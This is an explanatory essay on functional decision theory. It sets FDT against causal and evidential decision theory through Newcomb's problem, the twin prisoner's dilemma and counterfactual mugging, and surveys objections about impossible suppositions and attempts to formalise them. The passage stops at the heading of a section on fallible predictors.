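# Functional decision theory when it is uncertain how far two agents' choices depend on each other

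## What functional decision theory asks, and what it means for two choices to depend on one procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and picks the output that would be best if every instance of that procedure gave it. A copy of her, a computer simulation of her, or a predictor who works through her reasoning may carry out the same procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends it against two older rival theories.

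FDT gives its clearest advice when the other party runs exactly the same procedure on exactly the same inputs, but few pairs of agents do. Two people may reason similarly but not identically, a predictor may err, and two people's choices may match because of a shared upbringing rather than shared reasoning. In such cases, FDT's recommendation depends on how much of the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's procedure, and on what she should do when she cannot tell.

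### Expected utility and the three theories

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow. Most of them start from expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much she wants it. She values an act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If dollars measure utility, a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 is worth 30, and she should prefer it to a sure $20. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule roughly like this:

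EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and x is whatever the agent has observed. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o occurs, supposing that she does a. Adherents of all three theories accept the formula but disagree about the hooked arrow, that is, about what else an agent should suppose to be different when she supposes that she acts differently.

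Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, illustrates the disagreement. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would take only that box.

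Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given everything the act is evidence for. In EDT, the hooked arrow stands for ordinary conditional probability, P(o | x, a). Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the agent takes only that box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. Both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so she takes both.

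An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given its effects everywhere that procedure is used. The predictor made the forecast by modelling her procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", the forecast was very probably "one box" too, so she takes one box.

FDT and EDT agree on this problem, but FDT's method is closer to CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If an onlooker learns that she took the $1, he should guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would just have been poorer. CDT and FDT both use this second, counterfactual kind of supposition, but they differ over what else should change along with the act. In everyday decisions, where the act causes everything that correlates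 with it, all three theories give the same answer.

Others had come near FDT's central idea before 2017. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in another half of the universe who does whatever he does, and wrote of "quasi-causing" the double's acts. He could kill a bird there, for example, by throwing a stone here. Yudkowsky and Soares count the philosopher David Gauthier and Gary Drescher among their forerunners. Gauthier argued in 1994 that it can be rational to honour an assurance because giving it sincerely was worthwhile, and Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) defends cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The nearest ancestors are two posts from August 2009 on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced what people now call updateless decision theory. Six days later, Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) advised choosing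 as though one controls the output of the abstract computation one implements, in all its instances and simulations. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) developed that theory at length, and FDT has since replaced it.

### Subjunctive dependence

If two calculators are both computing 6288+1048, someone who sees the first display 7336 can be nearly sure that the second will too. This holds even though no signal passes between them, and they may be on opposite sides of the globe and differ in design. Their displays agree because both compute the same function, which has one value for those inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each calculator *subjunctively depends* on that function.

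Two calculators can give the same answer to a calculation without a shared history to explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators at different ends of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They use this example because calculators on Earth have much the same history, which could suggest that an ordinary common cause explains their agreement.

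*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* contains a stricter version of the argument. Calculators on Mars and Venus both multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the complete starting state of each machine but has not done the multiplication. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, someone who knows all the causes of two separate events and has seen none of their joint effects should treat the events as independent. Yet if she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she concludes that the Venus calculator does too. The displays are still linked for her because both depend on a product she had not worked out. Yudkowsky infers that her causal graph needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display. Kocurek, though a causal decision theorist himself, describes FDT in the same way in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*,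 where the output of the agent's algorithm is in effect a "common cause" of her decision and of the prediction.

Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever one of the calculators displays. What she writes depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. She does no arithmetic, so her case stretches the definition, which is about two systems that compute the same function. But she and the calculators on opposite sides of the universe pass the same test, which is whether something would have been different if the output had been. The calculators pass it without any causal link between them. Every causal dependence also passes it, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

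Finally, suppose that the Paris calculator is pink and that, by coincidence, a calculator in Tokyo is pink too. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. The match in colour is a merely statistical correlation, meaning that it would not persist if one of the calculators were a different colour. Such a correlation can also come from a common cause. Two calculators may both be pink because one factory manager ordered a vat of pink plastic. An observer then has excellent grounds for inferring one colour from the other, but repainting the first calculator would still not change the second.

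The same distinctions apply to agents, with a decision procedure in place of addition. A decision procedure is the function an agent carries out when she chooses, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her exact copy carries out the same function. A predictor may use a mental model of her, notes on scratch paper or a simulation, and to the extent that the model is accurate, the forecast and the act depend on the same function. This does not require backward causation. The agent does not believe that her choice sends anything to the predictor, just as neither calculator sends its answer to the other.

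One can object that this explanation is backwards, because a calculator's circuits determine which function it computes, and the function itself determines nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is. They need only the rule that when the agent imagines her procedure giving a different output, she changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output and nothing else. Following this rule still requires her to consider a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible, because a function cannot give an output other than the one it gives, just as 6288+1048 cannot equal 3159.

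### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to turn the idea into a rule. Each graph, G, has a node for each relevant fact and arrows from each node to the nodes it influences. P is a probability distribution over the values the nodes may take. Pearl's "do" operator represents an intervention. To carry out do(A = a), the agent sets node A to the value a, recomputes every node that can be reached from A by following the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

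A CDT agent who has observed x intervenes on the node for her physical act. She chooses the a that gives the highest value of

E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

An FDT agent intervenes on a node for what her procedure outputs when it receives x. She chooses the a that gives the highest value of

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, and E[V | …] is its expected value under the suppositions after the bar. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and FDT differ only in the arrows of their graphs. The CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her act to the prediction, so the prediction stays fixed as she varies the act. FDT's slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The FDT agent's graph has arrows from the procedure's output to both her act and the prediction, so changing the output changes both.

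The agent lists the outputs open to her. For each one, she sets the node for her procedure's output to that value, follows the effects along the graph's arrows, and calculates the expected utility of the resulting hypothetical world. She then gives the output with the highest expected utility. The graph is circular in that it includes the output of the procedure that consults it, but this is harmless because the agent needs only a place for that output, not its value in advance. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

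A more serious weakness is that FDT's formula takes the graph as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done this for the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. When it is unclear whether someone else's choice depends on the agent's procedure, she must judge that herself, and can use FDT only to decide how to act on that judgement.

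She need not be certain, though. A note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* extends the formula to an agent who spreads her belief over several graphs G₁, G₂ and so on:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) × P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a state of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state, and doᵢ is an intervention in graph i. In words, the agent works out the expected utility of an output separately in each graph and then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its graph. Suppose her only doubt is whether one other party's choice is settled by the same procedure as her own, and call the probability that it is q, the shared-procedure probability. Then two graphs are enough, one with an arrow from her procedure's output to the other party's act and one without:

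U(a) = q × U(a, if shared) + (1 − q) × U(a, if separate)

The weights in this average do not vary with a. Considering a generous output does not make an FDT agent more confident that the other party resembles her. For an EDT agent, the act could well be evidence about the resemblance, and her weights would then vary with a.

### Observations

The two intervention formulas also differ in how the agent uses what she sees. The CDT formula conditions on Obs = x, so the agent discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else. The FDT formula has no such condition, so the situations that her observation rules out stay in the calculation. The observation appears in the name of the node instead, so an agent who sees y rather than x intervenes on FDT(P, G, y) rather than FDT(P, G, x).

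Usually this makes no difference. It matters when the procedure's output on x affects what happens in situations where the agent never sees x. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai presents it as a short computer program. The agent has $100, and Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks her for the $100. On tails, Omega gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. If she now ignores the possibility of tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. If she still counts it, and Omega predicts perfectly, a procedure that pays on heads leaves her with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a procedure that refuses leaves her with $100 either way, so she pays under the FDT formula.

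Judging a choice this way, over all the situations the agent might have been in, is called updateless evaluation. In its fullest form, the agent compares policies, which are complete mappings from observations to acts, using the beliefs she held before she observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer that form of FDT, but they use the simpler one, which compares single acts, because as far as they can tell the two lead to different choices only in some dilemmas with several agents.

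An updateless agent still learns from evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible draw orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. A Bayesian who updates after every draw would state the same figure. The two agents differ only in cases like the mugging, where the updateless agent knows that the coin landed heads and still pays for a prize she knows she will not get. Kocurek counts such verdicts as one of FDT's two main problems, alongside its impossible suppositions.

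### Four ways in which dependence falls short

When two agents are exact copies, a change in one's output is also a change in the other's. Whenever the dependence is weaker, applying the FDT formula requires knowing how much the probability of the other party's act changes when the agent's output changes. With two options, that probability changes by 1 for an exact copy and by 0 for a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the agent's.

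Random error can make one copy's output differ from the procedure's result, as when a cosmic ray strikes a calculator and makes it show the wrong answer. Yudkowsky considers three calculators with slightly noisy transistors, two of which show 56,088 and the third 56,086. A sensible observer treats all three displays as imperfect reports of one result, rather than concluding that the third did a different calculation. The arrow from the procedure to the copy's act therefore stays in the graph but becomes less reliable. If a copy with two options takes the wrong one with probability e, changing the agent's output shifts the probability of the copy's act by 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 5% still leaves a shift of 0.9.

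An agent may be unsure whether the other party runs the same procedure as she does, even if neither makes mistakes. If they share a procedure, they always choose alike; otherwise, the other's choice does not depend on hers. If q is the probability that they share a procedure, changing the procedure's output shifts the probability of the other's choice by q. This differs from the match probability, m, which is the probability that the two choose alike for any reason. If q is 0.5 and an unrelated chooser would match the agent half the time by chance, m is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent who used 0.75 in place of q would overestimate how much the other's choice depends on hers.

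An agent can also be uncertain about how its own choice is produced. Kocurek notes that most people have no introspective access to the procedure by which they decide. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes an agent deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes the hands shake. Shooting is worth −30 to these people, because they miss, and 10 to everyone else. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work through, a share y of people act on hard-wired impulse whatever FDT recommends. The output "shoot" therefore adds (1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2 − 2y, which is positive whenever y is less than 1. If this kind of doubt is unrelated to the payoffs, it reduces the difference in value between the options but doesn't change their order. Doubt about another party can reverse the order, because it reduces the benefit of influencing that party but not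 what the agent gives up to do so.

Two procedures can be similar without being identical, and Dai lists some tractable cases. A second procedure may be logically equivalent to the agent's although its code is different. It may agree with hers on some inputs only, or return just the first part of her output. In each case, her output fixes the other's exactly wherever the two overlap. Two sisters might reason identically about money and quite differently about marriage, so their average rate of agreement would be a poor guide to either question. Most resemblances between people are looser than this. Levinstein and Soares hold that the output of a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent should still change with hers, but they concede that there is as yet no full theory of such similarity, a gap Yudkowsky had listed in 2009. Without a theory, no one can work out from a degree of resemblance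 how much the other's output should change with the agent's, since two procedures might share 95% of their steps and still diverge at the last one.

A prediction can correlate with an agent's choice without depending on her decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. The predictor is right about nearly all blue-eyed people, but no output of her procedure would change her eye colour, so none would shift the prediction.

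A record of past behaviour may not distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two people have made the same choice nine times out of ten. This fits a copy with an error rate of one in ten, which gives a shift of 0.8. It fits equally well with a q of 0.5 and an unrelated chooser who would have matched eight times in ten anyway, which gives a shift of 0.5. It also fits two people who share a background but no procedure, in which case an FDT agent should treat the other's choice as fixed.

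## Exact copies who choose in separate rooms

If one agent is an exact copy of the other and both face the same choice, they run the same procedure on the same inputs. The shared-procedure probability q is therefore 1, and both do whatever the procedure outputs. When two people merely have a record of agreement, it is uncertain whether they share a procedure, because the record does not show why they agree.

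Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own winnings. Each knows that the other reasons the same way from the same considerations. The table shows the agent's winnings, and her twin's mirror them.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
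|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### How the three agents choose

A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, because nothing she does in her room can affect it. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. The two acts are then worth:

Cooperate: p × 1,000,000

Defect: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Defecting comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

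An EDT agent lets the probability that her twin cooperates vary with her own act. Her cooperating is conclusive evidence that her twin cooperates too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates.

An FDT agent also cooperates, but she decides by intervening on her procedure's output. In her graph, arrows run from that output to both her own act and her twin's. Setting the output to "cooperate" puts them both in the top left cell of the table, and setting it to "defect" puts them both in the bottom right, so she compares winning $1,000,000 with winning $1,000. She gives her twin's winnings no weight, so she isn't cooperating out of goodwill.

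Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing, in 1979, that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. The agent gets the million if and only if her twin cooperates, and defecting adds $1,000 either way. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can complain that the predictor pays people for being irrational. That complaint is harder to make here, because the twin is only trying to win money herself and pays nobody.

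### A program and its copy

Computer programs, unlike human twins, can be exact copies of each other. Suppose a deterministic program wants money only for itself. Someone copies it perfectly, moves the copy so far away that no signal can pass between the two before both have chosen, and runs them in identical simulations of a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each program can either have $1,000,000 sent to the other or take $1,000 for itself, which gives the payoffs in the table.

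If the first program wants a particular sentence to appear on the distant whiteboard, it only has to write that sentence on its own board. It cannot make the two boards differ, even for a prize of ten million dollars, because the copy thinks of the same tricks at the same moment, and a coin tossed in one simulation lands the same way in the other. Some critics of CDT conclude that each program controls what the other writes, although neither causes it. They mean that the program can decide what the distant board will show and use this to get what it wants.

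This kind of control can extend to the past. Suppose someone made the copy on Monday and the programs choose on Friday. Monday's code and Friday's inputs together determine what both will do. If the program cooperates on Friday, an untouched backup from Monday, run on the same inputs, will cooperate too. The program has not changed anything about Monday, because the backup was always going to do this. Still, it was up to the program on Friday what the backup would do, provided that a deterministic agent can be free to choose, a view philosophers call compatibilism. Someone who rejects compatibilism has no reason to prefer CDT, because a deterministic program then has no choice for any decision theory to guide.

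FDT does not need a word as strong as "control". The relation is symmetric, so the copy controls the program as much as the reverse. It is simpler to say that one procedure determines what happens in both rooms. Anyone who finds control at a distance absurd can drop the word and still accept the assumption behind FDT's advice, that if the procedure's output were different, both boards would be different.

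Oddly, a program that follows CDT in this example also chooses by comparing two sums that it does not expect to receive. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that its copy will defect. The expected value under CDT is then $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. Yet the program knows that, because its copy is exact, it will get $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects.

### The causal theorist's reply

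Causal theorists accept that copies who cooperate fare better than copies who defect. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version with prison sentences, in which Twinky and her clone get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz, who had refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, holds that Twinky should confess because confessing dominates silence, meaning it is better for her whatever the clone does. In a March 2020 comment on the piece, he agrees that people who stay silent fare better and that, by hypothesis, they make the same choice as their twins, but he denies that this makes silence rational.

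On this view, an agent whose twin stays silent is lucky, and her own silence does nothing to cause the twin's. If the twin stays silent, she does better by confessing, and if the twin confesses, she has even more reason to confess. By the same reasoning, each cooperator who receives $1,000,000 could have had another $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance cannot settle the dispute, because every theory has its own version of it. To check whether one act dominates another, an agent must decide what to hold constant while she switches between them. Defecting dominates if she holds the twin's act constant, but if she holds constant the fact that both acts come from one function, the twins can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. The argument from dominance therefore assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives and gives no independent support for it.

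They also argue that CDT itself relies on an impossible supposition, because a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining that a sound calculator shows a wrong sum. Schwarz disagrees. When he considers what would happen if someone acted differently, he imagines that her decision function gave a different output as well. This seems right for a single agent, but it creates a problem when she has an exact copy. If her function outputs "cooperate" and the copy still defects, the two are no longer running the same function on the same inputs. That scenario is logically possible, but the other agent in it is not her exact copy.

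Schwarz adds that agents can also be designed to cooperate by making them care about each other. With the payoffs in the table, an agent who valued her twin's money as much as her own would compare their combined winnings. Cooperating would yield $2,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 if the twin cooperated, and $1,001,000 rather than $2,000 if the twin defected, so a CDT agent with those values would cooperate. Such concern may well explain why people often cooperate, but it changes the problem, which is about agents who care only for themselves. For those agents, the two sides agree about who gets what but disagree about whether winnings measure rationality.

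### What has to be the same

The argument for cooperating requires the two agents to compute the same function, but they need not be alike in every way. To draw the same picture on both whiteboards, the programs must match in every detail that affects their drawing. They could differ in some of those details and still make the same choice in the dilemma, as long as the part of each program that works through the payoffs and makes the choice is the same.

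The function must also receive the same relevant inputs. Suppose one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one. Strictly, their inputs differ, so they intervene on different nodes. But a sensible procedure first reduces the situation to the payoffs and the fact of the copying, ignoring the hat's colour. The step that makes the choice then gets the same inputs in both rooms, and the agent can intervene on that step's output. A procedure that favoured defection when the hat was red would break the link between the copies' choices.

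A more troublesome difference is a light in one room that comes on when the copy in the other room has chosen. The copy who sees it might think that the other's choice is already settled, so she may as well defect. The other copy sees no light, so she doesn't reason this way. Although they have the same code, they may choose differently, depending on how their procedure treats the light.

This is one of the cases in which it matters whether an FDT agent compares single acts or whole policies. Suppose the procedure takes the light into account, and that no arrow joins its output for "light on" to its output for "light off". An agent who sees the light and compares single acts treats her copy's choice as fixed, and defects. The copy, who sees no light, reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000. Now suppose that they compare policies before either knows who will see the light,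 and that each is equally likely to see it. The best policy is to cooperate whether the light is on or off, which is worth $1,000,000 to each agent. Defecting only when the light is on gives an agent $1,001,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $500,500. Defecting only when it is off has the same average, and defecting in both situations is worth $1,000.

If the light also revealed what the copy had chosen, the two agents could still choose differently. An agent who learns that her copy cooperated can defect without contradiction, as long as the copy did not receive the same message. If both receive the message "your copy cooperated", their inputs are identical again, so either both cooperate, or both defect and the message is false.

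The argument also holds if the twins choose at random. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an optimal procedure is deterministic even if it sometimes tells the agent to randomize, because it prescribes the same odds each time it meets the same problem. Suppose the twins' shared procedure prescribes cooperating with probability r, and each twin randomizes independently. Weighting the four cells of the table by their probabilities gives each twin an expected payoff of 1,000 + 999,000r dollars. The twins may now act differently, but any change in r changes both twins' odds equally, and the expected payoff is highest when r is 1, which means always cooperating.

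### Supposing what cannot happen

The case for cooperating depends on ruling out the two cells of the table in which the copies act differently. But a deterministic program that will defect on given inputs cannot cooperate on them, so the top left cell, in which both cooperate, is just as impossible. Suppose an onlooker knows the code and has worked out that both programs defect. She can prove that if the first had cooperated, its copy would have too, because they run the same code. She can also prove that if the first had cooperated, its copy would still have defected, because the copy's code outputs "defect". FDT requires the agent to rely on the first of these conditionals and disregard the second, but logic alone gives no reason to do so.

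Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally like an operator, called "true", that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs to fit a world where the sentence holds. The agent could then apply it to the sentence "my procedure outputs 'cooperate'" to see what would follow. They admit they do not know how to define this operator, so their formula takes the graph as given. They consider this assumption fair because CDT also starts from a causal graph.

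*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a model in which each variable has an equation that fixes its value from other variables, and the modeller intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value. To model the twins, an FDT agent needs three variables: F for the procedure's output, A for her act and B for her twin's. Two of the equations are A = F and B = F. The third gives F its actual value, and she replaces it with F = "cooperate". A and B then also equal "cooperate". Even if F's actual value is "defect", there is no contradiction, because nothing left in the model implies that value.

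This works only because someone has already written down B = F. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the difficulty an agent would face in finding that equation herself. She would have to recognise her own algorithm in another machine even if its code were written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately scrambled. An exact copy avoids this difficulty because the two programs match line by line. The missing account of the graph therefore matters least in the twin dilemma, and matters more as the programs become less alike.

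Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant in which the agent supposes that she used a different procedure, which is at least possible, rather than that her actual procedure gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the procedure she actually runs. If she imagines running another one, she must also imagine that the predictor's model of her actual procedure gave the other procedure's answer, which is impossible for the same reason.

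### Schwarz's three worries

Schwarz objects that far too much may follow from an impossible supposition. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, a rule called the principle of explosion. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then it is true that if the procedure had output "defect", the twin would have defected, but it is equally true that the twin would have cooperated, or that the room would have contained a round square.

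The graph protects FDT from explosion because an agent who uses the three-variable model only recomputes A and B, without working out what follows logically from F = "cooperate". But if she added enough arithmetic to the model to work out what her procedure really outputs, the contradiction would return. She therefore needs to know what to leave out, and the formula doesn't specify this.

The second worry is that an agent's beliefs under supposition may violate the ordinary laws of probability. An agent who supposes that her procedure outputs "cooperate" presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the procedure outputs "defect". She is then certain of some premises and certain that their consequence is false. Schwarz points out that this also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT. The theorem derives expected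 utility from more basic rules about preference, but Joyce assumes that the agent's beliefs stay coherent under supposition.

Kocurek answers this by suggesting that an agent who supposes something impossible is in effect giving some of her words a different meaning. If she supposes that a sentence and its negation are both true, she cannot mean by "not" what a classical logician means. A theorist who describes her beliefs can keep the classical "not" for stating the laws of probability and use another symbol for hers. Her beliefs then obey the laws as the theorist states them, so impossible suppositions need not make her probabilities incoherent. This does not settle which new meanings she should consider. Kocurek accepts that only some will be reasonable, depending on the context.

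Schwarz's last worry is how far a supposed change in the function's output spreads. Philosophers have a fair understanding of what it means to suppose that one event had gone differently at one time. A function's output has no time or place, so supposing it different affects every agent who ever runs the function on that input. It is also unclear whether the function's other outputs change. An agent who imagines defecting against her twin for these prizes may also have to imagine that her procedure defects when the prizes are a dollar larger, or that it breaks promises. If she does, she might choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would bring in another. A graph with one node for each input avoids this by leaving the other outputs unchanged, but whoever draws the graph chooses to do this, and the example of the light showed that this choice can alter the recommendation.

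### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They suggest that an FDT agent has an easier task, because she only needs to know how a few things, such as a prediction, would differ if her procedure had a different output. People can also, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and take this into account.

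This reply is good evidence that impossible suppositions can be useful, but its example does not quite match the FDT agent's situation. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true can reason about both answers as she would about any other uncertain fact. An FDT agent may be nearly certain what she will do, as Yudkowsky and Soares say she will be in Newcomb's problem, and must still work out what would happen if she did something else.

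An EDT agent who is certain that she will defect has a related problem, because evaluating cooperation requires her to condition on an event with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she will not consider cooperating at all. Schwarz disagrees, and cites many authors who hold that such conditional probabilities can be well defined.

Two other examples come closer to the reasoning FDT requires. Soares and Fallenstein use the claim that P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People can describe how the internet's encryption would fail if P = NP, and their description would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP. Yudkowsky and Soares use Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved. They say elliptic curves would have different properties if the theorem were false. In both cases, people know which connections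 to follow because they understand the subject well. The examples show that experts can reason this way, but not that there is a rule an agent could apply to a new case.

The agent also cannot simply pretend not to know what she will do and then reason as the mathematician does. She could then ask what else is probable given that her procedure outputs "defect", but that is a question about evidence, and the output may be evidence about many things that do not depend on it, such as how she was brought up. FDT would need some way to exclude those correlations to remain distinct from EDT.

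### Attempts to define the supposition

Kocurek questions whether FDT needs impossible suppositions. The phrase "my procedure's output" can mean the output of one particular function, which could not have been different, or the output of whatever procedure the agent happens to run, which could have been different because she could have run another procedure. Schwarz similarly asks why an FDT agent does not just suppose that she is the kind of agent who would choose a given act. Kocurek argues that the second reading still supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and that it suits most people better because they do not know what procedure they run.

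On the second reading, much depends on how the twins came to be alike. If someone made the second program by copying the first, then a different first program would have meant a different copy, and the agent can suppose that both would have cooperated. But if aliens at the other end of the universe independently wrote the same program, theirs would have stayed the same even if the agent had run a different one. The second reading therefore seems to lose the feature that distinguished subjunctive dependence from a common cause. Kocurek also accepts that this reading does not help an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain whatever its output. A program that can read its own source code may be in that position, so the agents for whom FDT's advice is clearest may be the ones who cannot avoid the impossible supposition.

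Soares and Fallenstein tried to replace the graph with a search for proofs. Their algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the available acts in turn, looking for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if the agent chooses that act, the outcome follows. It returns the first act for which it finds one. In their version of the twin dilemma, the agent gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. There is no proof that either act leads to 3, so the algorithm moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads there, and cooperates.

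The method can fail badly on other programs. Suppose three acts, High, Medium and Low, lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. The algorithm has to find the best act for a program that always outputs Low. It can be proved that this program does not output Medium, so by the principle of explosion it can also be proved that if the program outputs Medium, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm checks Medium before High, it wrongly picks Medium.

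The algorithm avoids this mistake when the program it examines is itself. If arithmetic proved that it would not choose a certain act, then by the principle of explosion there would also be a proof that the act led to the best outcome. The algorithm would then choose that act, unless it had already found the same kind of proof for another act. So it can rule out an act in advance only if some other act really does lead to the best outcome. The method therefore works for exact copies, but it needs an impossibly powerful machine to check whether proofs exist, and it cannot handle outcomes that depend on chance.

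Another approach makes the supposition consistent by having the agent forget something. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes replacing the agent's function with a similar one that gives the other output, and making the same replacement in everything linked to it. The agent first erases what she knows about her own choice, then compares all the agents she might be, given what she still knows. In the twin dilemma, she could consistently be a cooperator with a cooperating twin or a defector with a defecting twin. But Chris_Leong leaves open how similar the replacement must be and which facts to erase. In a later post, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong reports having made no further progress and says the problem is circular, because we can judge ways of handling counterfactuals only from within some view of them.

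Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, gives an agent a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent judges each option by its worst result in the set. Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to make decisions when the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider, or when the environment can simulate what the agent will do. A decision rule for this framework, disambiguative decision theory, followed in 2025. To assess a policy, the agent counts losses only in situations where its behaviour fits that policy, and counts zero everywhere else. It then finds the policy's highest expected loss across all the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy for which that loss is lowest.

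In the twin dilemma, her set needs just two distributions, one in which both twins cooperate and one in which both defect. Her loss is how far she falls short of $1,001,000. If she cooperates, her loss is $1,000 under the first distribution and zero under the second, because she does not cooperate in it. Her highest loss from cooperating is therefore $1,000, while her highest loss from defecting is $1,000,000. So she cooperates, without supposing that a function has an output it does not have. She only needs to believe that the twins will match, which she could learn from experience.

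The rule does not yet replace FDT's suppositions everywhere. A proof shows that it agrees with FDT once a problem repeats often enough, but only for problems in which the success of the best policy does not depend on what it prescribes in situations that never arise. The proof also assumes FDT's suppositions. Adding the same amount to every loss can change what the rule recommends, but not what CDT, EDT or FDT recommends.

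Logicians have meanwhile continued to study impossible suppositions for their own sake. On the standard accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every conditional that starts from an impossibility is true, so it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, avoid this result by separating different kinds of impossibility. Gold cannot have atomic number 50, but one can suppose that it does and keep reasoning with classical logic, concluding, for instance, that it would still be a metal. Outright contradictions belong to a further set of worlds where the laws of logic may fail.

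In their system, an impossible supposition does not imply every conclusion, which answers Schwarz's first worry in principle. Applying the system to FDT would still require deciding which kind of impossibility a wrong output is, and which impossible worlds to consider when supposing such an output. That selection of worlds is an input to the logic, just as the graph is an input to FDT.

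## A predictor who is sometimes wrong

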